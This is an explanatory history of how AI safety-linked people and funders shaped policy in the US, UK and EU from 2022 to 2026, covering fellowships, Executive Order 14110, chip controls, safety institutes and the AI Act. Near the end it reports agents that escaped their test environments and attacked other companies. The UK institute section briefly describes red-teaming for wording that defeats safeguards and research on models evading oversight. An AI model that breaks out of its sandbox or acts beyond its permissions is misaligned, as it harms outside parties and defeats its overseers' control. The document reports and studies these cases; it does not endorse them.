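Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI, helped recruit CSET's first staff. He found that hiring technical experts with no policy experience was risky and that he had few programmes where he could send them for training. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he explains that Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a trial fellowship because he had neither a registered charity nor experience running one. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. The project then became an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

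Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms for the 2027 class:

1. Horizon selects the fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Applicants need to know a technology such as AI or biotechnology, but they don't need policy experience.
2. From January to March, fellows train part-time and mostly online. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos for it, then meet policy experts in Washington.
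3. Fellows decide which congressional offices, agencies or think tanks to approach. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare, and the hosts decide whom to take.
4. The fellow works full-time for the host, which directs the work, while Horizon pays the salary. A placement lasts six months for junior fellows and a year for others, who may get a second term.

Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023. In the 2027 class, fellows will earn $130,000, junior fellows, who may work only at think tanks, will earn $78,000, and those in a new senior grade will earn at least $190,000. Zwetsloot wanted the salary high enough that people could afford to take part, but low enough to put off anyone who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

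The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone, usually for up to two years, while they stay on a nonprofit's payroll. Press accounts cite the same law for fellows in Congress, where each chamber also has ethics rules for staff paid by outsiders. Scientific societies have paid for scientists to work in Congress since 1973, long before Horizon existed.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026 and had another 35 in training, according to its job notice *Senior Program Associate*. Horizon also says that over 90% of its former fellows have gone on to full-time policy or government work. It chose them partly because they wanted such careers, so the figure doesn't show how many would have done this work without the fellowship.

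### Washington in 2023

Congress began to debate AI seriously on 16 May, when Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. In June the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced a series of closed forums at which experts would help senators prepare AI laws. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised at the White House to have their models tested before release, among other voluntary commitments. Four days later, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified before the same subcommittee as Altman. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks.

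In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system. Schumer held his first forum on the 13th, with Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the guests. Everyone raised a hand when he asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, a question that left open what the role should be.

Six days later, another Senate subcommittee asked three think-tank experts about AI and national security. U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023) names them as Jeff Alstott of RAND, Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen, who ran an AI centre at a Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy had supported RAND and CSET heavily.

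Alstott had recently worked on technology and national security at the White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told senators that existing models could already help people outside governments carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. In January 2024, RAND's own researchers reported that a language model gave teams planning a biological attack no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. This made the threat from existing models look less alarming, although they might still have given some help.

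In 2016 the Obama administration concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, and two days later Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. On 6 December Schumer held a forum on "doomsday scenarios", attended by Bengio, Russell, MIRI head Malo Bourgon and the sceptic Andrew Ng.

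The forums had less effect on policy than this attention suggested. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development and left most questions about regulation to Senate committees. Congress did not pass the licensing plan.

### The fellows in Politico's report

In mid-October 2023, a little over two weeks before Biden signed the order, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarises the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Schumer's three main partners on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.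 Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees helping to write AI rules.

Nobody seriously disputes that the network placed these people. Open Philanthropy had published many of its grants, so Lazzaro's claim that it was using its influence "covertly" overstates the secrecy. But the public would have struggled to connect a grant on a foundation's website with an adviser in a particular senator's office.

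Politico's sources also argued that the fellows drew attention to distant risks and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately. They saw a conflict of interest as well, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose business new laws would affect. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to licensing because only some companies could afford to comply, and it would entrench those that already dominated the market.

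Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in screening, training or placing fellows. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* quotes him as saying that Horizon's founders worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had a legal entity that could pay fellows directly. So the separation was weaker in the first year than it later became, though Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently even then. He also said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. When asked about fellows from big AI companies, he said that some former employees of such companies are quite critical of them.

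These answers deal well with the suspicion that a donor was giving fellows instructions, but less well with the donor's less direct influence. A foundation that pays for specialists in AI and biotechnology increases the number of people in Washington who work on those subjects, even if it never asks them to support a bill. This can still serve the public when offices lack expertise. One fellow did work unrelated to superintelligence, helping to run a government programme that sent out free Covid tests.

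The sums were also small compared with ordinary lobbying. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, while five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022. The comparison understates a fellow's value, because a fellow may already be in the meetings that a lobbyist has to request.

### Influence on the agenda

It is much harder to show that the fellows changed what senators discussed. Heinrich, Rounds and Young helped Schumer organise the forums, so their aides may have had chances to suggest topics and guests. But Altman had publicly called for licensing months before Blumenthal and Hawley proposed it, and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings had been in the newspapers since May. Only one of Schumer's nine forums focused on catastrophe. Others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, which suggests the fellows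 had not displaced those subjects.

In a more recent example, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that the Republican senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office while he and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren were criticising the chip maker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before foreign ones. The bill suited the many effective altruists who favour limits on chip sales to China, but many Republicans with no ties to the movement wanted the same thing. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version.

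Horizon had by then placed nine fellows in Republican offices in Congress and six in Democratic ones. A source close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism or export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considers it improper for fellows to work on laws in which their funders have an interest. His objection would hold even if every fellow acted in good faith. The best remedy is probably for offices to disclose who pays their staff and what those people work on.

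### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order covered discrimination, privacy, jobs and many other subjects, but section 4 was closest to the community's concerns. It applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) annotated, defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are, or could easily become, good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

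That definition is hard to apply before a model exists, so section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set temporary numerical limits. A developer had to report to the government if it trained, or intended to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The developer had to report:

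- its training plans and how it protected the training from intruders;
- who held the finished model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and how they were secured;
- the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do harm.

Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and computing power. Running at exactly that speed, a cluster would take 10²⁶/10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the reporting threshold for a model. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of a cluster's maximum, so it would actually take about a month.

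A compute threshold is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, and because huge clusters are hard to hide. The threshold was also high enough to spare universities and small companies. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

A computation threshold has a weakness, because it measures the size of the training effort rather than the danger of the resulting model. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the amount required falls threefold each year, roughly the pace Epoch AI has estimated for language models, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations in one year will need 10²⁶/3³, or about 4 × 10²⁴, three years later, and a fixed limit would miss it. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to update the figures.

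Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The order required developers to give the government information, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. Companies began reporting in early 2024, and that September the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

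### RAND's part in the drafting

RAND's contribution to section 4 is the best evidence that people in the network changed federal rules. In December 2023 Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the finding the following September in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, also claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations to the Senate. The texts are close, but the order was weaker:

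| Alstott's proposal, September 2023 | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips report and secure them, and check their customers | Made owners report larger clusters; planned rules for cloud companies to report some foreign customers |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations keep them secure | Made developers report how they protected such models |
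| Independent assessors check these models, and unsafe ones may be held back | Made developers report the results of their own tests |
| Companies can share safety problems under legal protection | Created no general protection of this kind |
| Sellers of DNA synthesis services and machines check their customers | Encouraged suppliers to check customers |
| Suppliers screen synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences | Tied federal research money to buying from suppliers that screen |

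The cluster limit was far looser than Alstott's. In 2023, one of Nvidia's best chips performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usually used for training, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to reach the limit of 10²⁰.

The exact match on the 10²⁶ limit for models proves little on its own. Markus Anderljung and colleagues had used the same number as an example that July in a paper on regulating the most advanced models. Alstott had also worked alongside White House technology staff before joining RAND, so influence could have run in either direction. Without Politico's report of written drafts, the match could have come from discussion among a small number of specialists.

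RAND described its role as more modest. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson said that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Another spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND's job was to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. But a few days before Biden signed it, Matheny told staff in an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action expected the next week. The two statements are compatible if his staff did the work and he only described it. White House officials still decided what to accept, and the table suggests they left out the strictest parts.

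Cruz used the drafts to support a much broader charge, that the order was a plan to control speech and protect powerful companies. Section 4 gives little support to the claim about speech. It mostly concerns weapons, cyberattacks and reporting by the largest developers, although it also asks for guidance on labelling synthetic media. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, since most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

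His criticism of Matheny's links to Anthropic was stronger. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was a member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic was one of the few companies the order was likely to affect. Matheny left the trust that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. It would have been better if he had left before his staff began advising the White House on rules that would apply to Anthropic.

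### Chip export controls

The community's ideas also reached a policy that outlasted Biden's order. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSET had been publishing on the subject since 2019. Its researchers showed that the United States and a few allies dominated the supply of equipment China would need, which made controls practical. Saif Khan, who had written much of this work, had joined the White House by the time the restrictions came out.

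In October 2023 the government closed a gap that had let Nvidia sell China chips just below the original limits. Matheny told RAND's staff at the same internal meeting that their work had also informed new export controls.

The network's influence on chip controls is easier to believe because its members supplied technical detail for a policy that powerful officials already wanted. Most of those officials mainly wanted to slow China's military. People worried about losing control of AI had another reason to support the restrictions, which might leave fewer countries able to build dangerous systems. But the policy encourages China to develop its own chips, and could make it harder to reach the international agreement on AI that many in the community want. Officials would probably have imposed some controls without CSET, but perhaps later and with more gaps.

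### The US AI Safety Institute

The institute that Harris announced opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops measurement standards. In February 2024 the Commerce Department chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, to direct it. Two months later, the department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety, to design tests for AI models' abilities that might threaten national security.

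Christiano had strong technical credentials from his work on human feedback at OpenAI. He was also one of the best-known people in the community, and had estimated a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that killed most people. VentureBeat reported in March, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at the standards agency were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. He left Anthropic's trust to take the post.

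His appointment put someone from the community in charge of government tests, but the institute had no power to demand access to a model or stop its release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release. The institute remained much smaller than its British counterpart.

### After January 2025

Trump revoked the order, including its reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, and three days later ordered officials to review the policies that had come from it. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order he signed that December, still cites the January instruction as the basis of American policy. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress. In April 2024 RAND researchers had pointed out that a new president could overturn this one and suggested that Congress consider more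 permanent laws.

The institute stayed in the Commerce Department, but in June 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that standards would no longer limit innovators. The center continued to work with companies voluntarily on tests for cyber and biological risks, and it also tested Chinese models for security weaknesses. Testing survived largely because officials could justify it without mentioning extinction, since the new administration regarded cyber and biological risks as matters of national security.

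The chip controls survived too, with exceptions. Trump scrapped a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, and in December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell China a powerful but older chip, with the government taking a quarter of the proceeds. The fellows had support in both parties, and Horizon continued to place people under Trump. Some of its former fellows now work at the State Department and the Pentagon.

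In 2026 the Trump administration restored part of what it had abolished. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains Executive Order 14409, which created a category of "covered frontier models" so that the government could examine their security risks early. Some of the tasks in the order resemble those in Biden's. But the new oversight is voluntary, and companies do not need a licence or clearance to release a model.

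On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other news reports, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Most of the same companies had made voluntary promises to the government in July 2023, before Biden's order required any of them to report on their models.

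## Britain, the European Union and the international summits

The British government changed its policy on advanced AI within eight months. In March 2023 it planned to leave AI to existing regulators and considered existential risk improbable. By early November it had announced an AI safety institute and persuaded 27 other countries, including the United States and China, to sign a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The European Union took longer but went further, imposing legal duties on the developers of such models.

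### From the white paper to the summit

In its white paper of March 2023, the UK government set out principles such as fairness and transparency and asked existing regulators to apply them without a new law. It mentioned existential risk once, in a box about a planned central team that would monitor risks outside any single regulator's remit. It listed existential risk among "high impact but low probability" risks and added that its approach meant tolerating some risk. Researchers at CSER, the Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, found even this encouraging and looked forward to advising the government.

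Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, funded AI before he said much about its dangers. On 24 April he announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would build "sovereign" British capability in models like the one behind ChatGPT and spread them through the economy and public services. Officials promised that the models would be safe, largely so that businesses and the public would trust and adopt them.

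A month later Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Sunak was therefore discussing the subject with the companies before the extinction statement, which all three executives signed, came out six days later. In June he announced that Britain would host a summit. Policymakers were then "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

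On 18 June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI Report*, to chair the taskforce. In April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning against a race to "God-like AI". He had also invested in Anthropic, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. By then officials were calling safety research a key focus for the coming months, and the companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

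That October Sunak was pressing other governments to accept the words "catastrophic harm" in the summit's text (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). A week later he repeated the extinction statement's message in a speech, but he also said that people would lose control of AI only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told the public not to lose sleep over it, and declined to rush into regulation. His estimate of the danger had hardly changed since the white paper, but he had become willing to spend money and diplomatic effort on it.

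### How much the community explains

People in or near the AI safety community were close to most of these decisions. Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on the taskforce and helped prepare the summit, told an effective altruism conference in London that June that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government or going there on secondment. The government said he was not part of the core movement. David Krueger joined the taskforce as a researcher, and one of his doctoral students, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had been advising the technology department since April. Jess Whittlestone, of the think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), arranged to work there one day a week before the summit. CLTR's main funder was Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations had received money from donors connected with effective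 altruism.

These ties were less decisive than they look, given the order of events. The taskforce announced its partners in September, and CLTR took a paper on licensing the most powerful models to the prime minister's advisers only after Sunak had announced the summit. Neither can have caused a change that had already begun. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and effective altruist, said that think tanks like his had petitioned the government for years and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. CLTR's response to the white paper, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, likewise cited outside developments since March, including heightened concern about risks to society as a whole.

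Every European government saw ChatGPT and read the same open letters, yet in November France and Germany were trying to weaken the European rules for such models, so ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation either. Britain had DeepMind's headquarters and the institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. It also had a prime minister who wanted the country to be a "science and technology superpower" and needed an international role for it outside the European Union. Hosting a summit was an easy way to get one, since he did not have to pass a law.

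Sunak's ambitions and the company leaders therefore probably explain the decision to hold a summit better than the network does. The network had more effect on what the government did next. Ministers wanted people who could test a model for dangerous abilities within months, and few people outside the companies and the community had ever tried to do so. Without people able to do this work, the £100 million might well have gone to computing infrastructure and public services, as the government first intended.

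### What the countries agreed at Bletchley

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later. The UK government published the full text and the list of signatories as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

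Most of the text concerns "frontier" AI, which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time, plus some narrow systems with harmful abilities. They named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as the two sources of danger. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase that included the word Sunak had wanted. The text does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

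The declaration is not binding. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, which could differ by country. The gain for the AI safety community was that alignment, its central concern and a fringe subject a year earlier, now appeared in a text signed by both the United States and China. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, made a voluntary agreement with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

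Over a hundred trade unions, rights groups and researchers had written to Sunak before the summit to say that it marginalised the people AI affected most. Vice-President Kamala Harris made a similar point in London on the first day, when she asked whether it isn't existential for an elderly man if a faulty algorithm cancels his health cover. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues more generally that talk of existential risk in 2023 often drew attention away from enforcing existing laws against companies.

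The organisers answered that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation, whereas nobody was responsible for frontier AI. They could also point to the declaration, whose signatories called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important". That is a reasonable defence of one meeting's agenda, but a sentence in a declaration does not help someone whose loan application an algorithm has wrongly rejected.

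Officials had written in the March white paper, before the government took up existential risk, that their approach would "not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage". People harmed by existing systems therefore did not lose a planned law to the summit, but they did lose some of the government's attention. The claim of displacement became stronger in February 2025, when ministers renamed the new institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

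### The British institute

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and since the 2025 change of name it has been the AI Security Institute. Early in 2024 it described four main ways of testing a model:

- Automated tests put large sets of questions or tasks to the model and score the answers.
- In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, for instance by finding wording that defeats its safeguards.
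- Uplift studies measure how much the model helps people with a harmful task, as in Anthropic's trial on biological weapons.
- Agent tests give the model tools such as a web browser and see how much of a long task it can finish alone.

The AI Security Institute also studies how to align and control models, and whether they could copy themselves or evade oversight. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety in 2024. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team and was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, now head of the research organisation Resolution. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which chose 60 projects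 in February 2026, by which time partners had raised the total available to £27 million.

The institute outlasted the Conservative government that created it. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but had not passed them when Andy Burnham became prime minister two years later. Burnham's government moved responsibility for the institute from the technology department to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its previous annual budget.

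Several things protected the institute. It wrote no regulations, so companies had little reason to campaign against it and an incoming minister had nothing to repeal. It could pay above civil-service rates and offered researchers unusual access to unreleased models, which helped it keep people the companies wanted. Like its American counterpart, it could justify most of its work as national security. The new name made that easier to explain but made the original purpose less visible.

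It was also useful abroad. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. They argue that such access gives Britain influence with countries that build more powerful AI than it does. Cavanaugh is a fellow at GovAI, a think tank within the AI safety community, so he is sympathetic, but governments of both parties funded it over three years, which supports his view.

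The institute's access to models is also its weakness, because no British law obliges a company to submit a model or to delay a release if the test results are bad. The government depends on the same companies in other ways, since OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in model credits for its new biosecurity laboratory. If the institute embarrassed a company too often, the company might wait longer before giving it access to new models.

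### The international scientific report

After Bletchley, ministers told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. It became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full one in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts write it, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 governments. The British institute provides the secretariat.

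People often compare the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, to the reports of the UN's climate panel. Governments approve the panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. Bengio's team takes comments from governments but decides for itself what to publish. That lets it keep up with a fast-moving subject, but it also means that no government is committed to the findings.

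The 2025 edition of the report is balanced, although Bengio had signed both public warnings of 2023. It covers bias, privacy, jobs and energy use alongside weapons and loss of control, and recommends no particular policy. It describes experts as divided on loss of control. Some find it implausible, others think it likely, and others see a modest probability that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This last view is roughly the position of the 2023 white paper.

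### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when few officials had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI by purpose, so a system that ranked job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk and had to meet strict requirements. A model that could rank applicants, write code and answer medical questions had no single purpose, so most of the requirements would have fallen on whoever put it to a particular use.

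The Future of Life Institute (FLI) noticed the gap that year and lobbied to close it. Large AI companies resisted. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and Google and Microsoft also wanted the duties to fall mainly on the businesses that deployed a model. After ChatGPT's release, the FLI had allies who disagreed with it on most other issues. In April 2023, more than 50 researchers and organisations, including Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute, argued that the law must cover general-purpose models because their flaws would spread to every product built on them. In June, the European Parliament voted to impose duties on such models.

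The most dangerous opposition came in November from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which proposed that developers follow codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France had Mistral, a promising young AI company whose adviser and co-founder Cédric O had been the country's digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies warned that heavy rules would leave Europe dependent on American models. Safety organisations campaigned for binding duties on the largest models. One of them, The Future Society, had proposed tiers of obligation that September.

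EU negotiators agreed on two tiers of rules for general-purpose models in December 2023. All developers of these models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though the duties are lighter for open models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also run tests that include attacks on the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. The Commission may apply the stricter rules to a dangerous model below the threshold, and may change the threshold.

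The number of operations depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token, or piece of a word, in the training data, so

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations, nearly four times the European threshold. That threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's executive order, and low enough to cover GPT-4, which people were already using.

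It is hard to say how much of this the safety organisations achieved. They pressed for the inclusion of general-purpose models before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone else did, but lawmakers would probably have noticed the gap in 2023 without them. It is also unclear who first proposed the exact figure. The Act's wording is better evidence of their influence. A recital describing systemic risks repeats the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. These are the safety community's concerns, and they reached the Act partly through the British summit.

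Members of the safety community had a larger part in the details, which the Act left to a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the code, and Rajkumar, the former British adviser, was a vice-chair of the same group. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of another. The code was published in July 2025 and requires developers of the largest models to assess the risks of loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

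### What the European Union can enforce

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed part of the AI Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the dates:

| Rules | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
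| Telling people when they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Critics of the Bletchley agenda could find support in this table. The rules closest to the AI safety community's worries are in force, but those against unfair hiring and lending software have been delayed, so a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in 2026 still lacks the protection the Act promised. The official reasons for the delay were unfinished technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, so it is not evidence that one group of campaigners beat another.

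The Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But its evaluation unit had 36 staff in summer 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The British institute had nearly three times as many technical staff but could not penalise developers.

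On 24 August the European Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies, and formal investigations could follow. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that both developers had filed incident reports, but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

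Her remarks expose a weakness in the law, which depends on developers to notice and report their own failures. That month, a group of safety organisations, with Stuart Russell among the co-signatories, asked European leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims and to use fines and bans where necessary. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their letter. Uuk writes for the FLI, which has campaigned for the same rules since 2021. The community that lobbied for the European rules now helps to run them. Uuk reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to build CSER, chairs the scientific panel that can alert the Commission to dangerous models. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, which helped to write the letter.

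### From Seoul to Geneva

The summits dropped the word "safety" from their titles after the first one. Britain and South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and gave innovation and inclusion the same prominence as safety. The summit still produced much that mattered to people worried about catastrophe. Besides the companies' promises on scaling policies, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their safety institutes in a network, and a larger group agreed to determine which risks would be severe enough to count as intolerable. China attended but did not sign.

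France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment. J. D. Vance, the new American vice-president, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain, which had started the summits, did not sign, and neither did the United States. Startups Magazine mentions concerns about national security and global governance. Britain objected that the text included too little about security.

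India followed with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By then the institutes had renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The hosts' interests explain the summits' shift away from safety better than President Trump's election does. The word "safety" had gone from the title in Seoul six months before he won, and France had also chosen its theme by then. Each government wanted a summit that suited its own economy, and apart from Britain none of the hosts had a strong existential-risk community at home. France wanted to catch up with American companies, and India wanted AI for farming, health and public services. As more countries joined, a larger share of them had no frontier company to restrain and worried more about being left out. The new American government then made the change harder to reverse. The shock of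 ChatGPT had also faded without a catastrophe, and the summits had no permanent staff to carry Bletchley's agenda from one host to the next.

The United Nations has involved the most countries but paid the least attention to the community's concerns. In July 2023 Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI, where a co-founder of Anthropic spoke. Two years later the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke there for about 40 governments. He warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, the harms that critics had accused the Bletchley organisers of neglecting.

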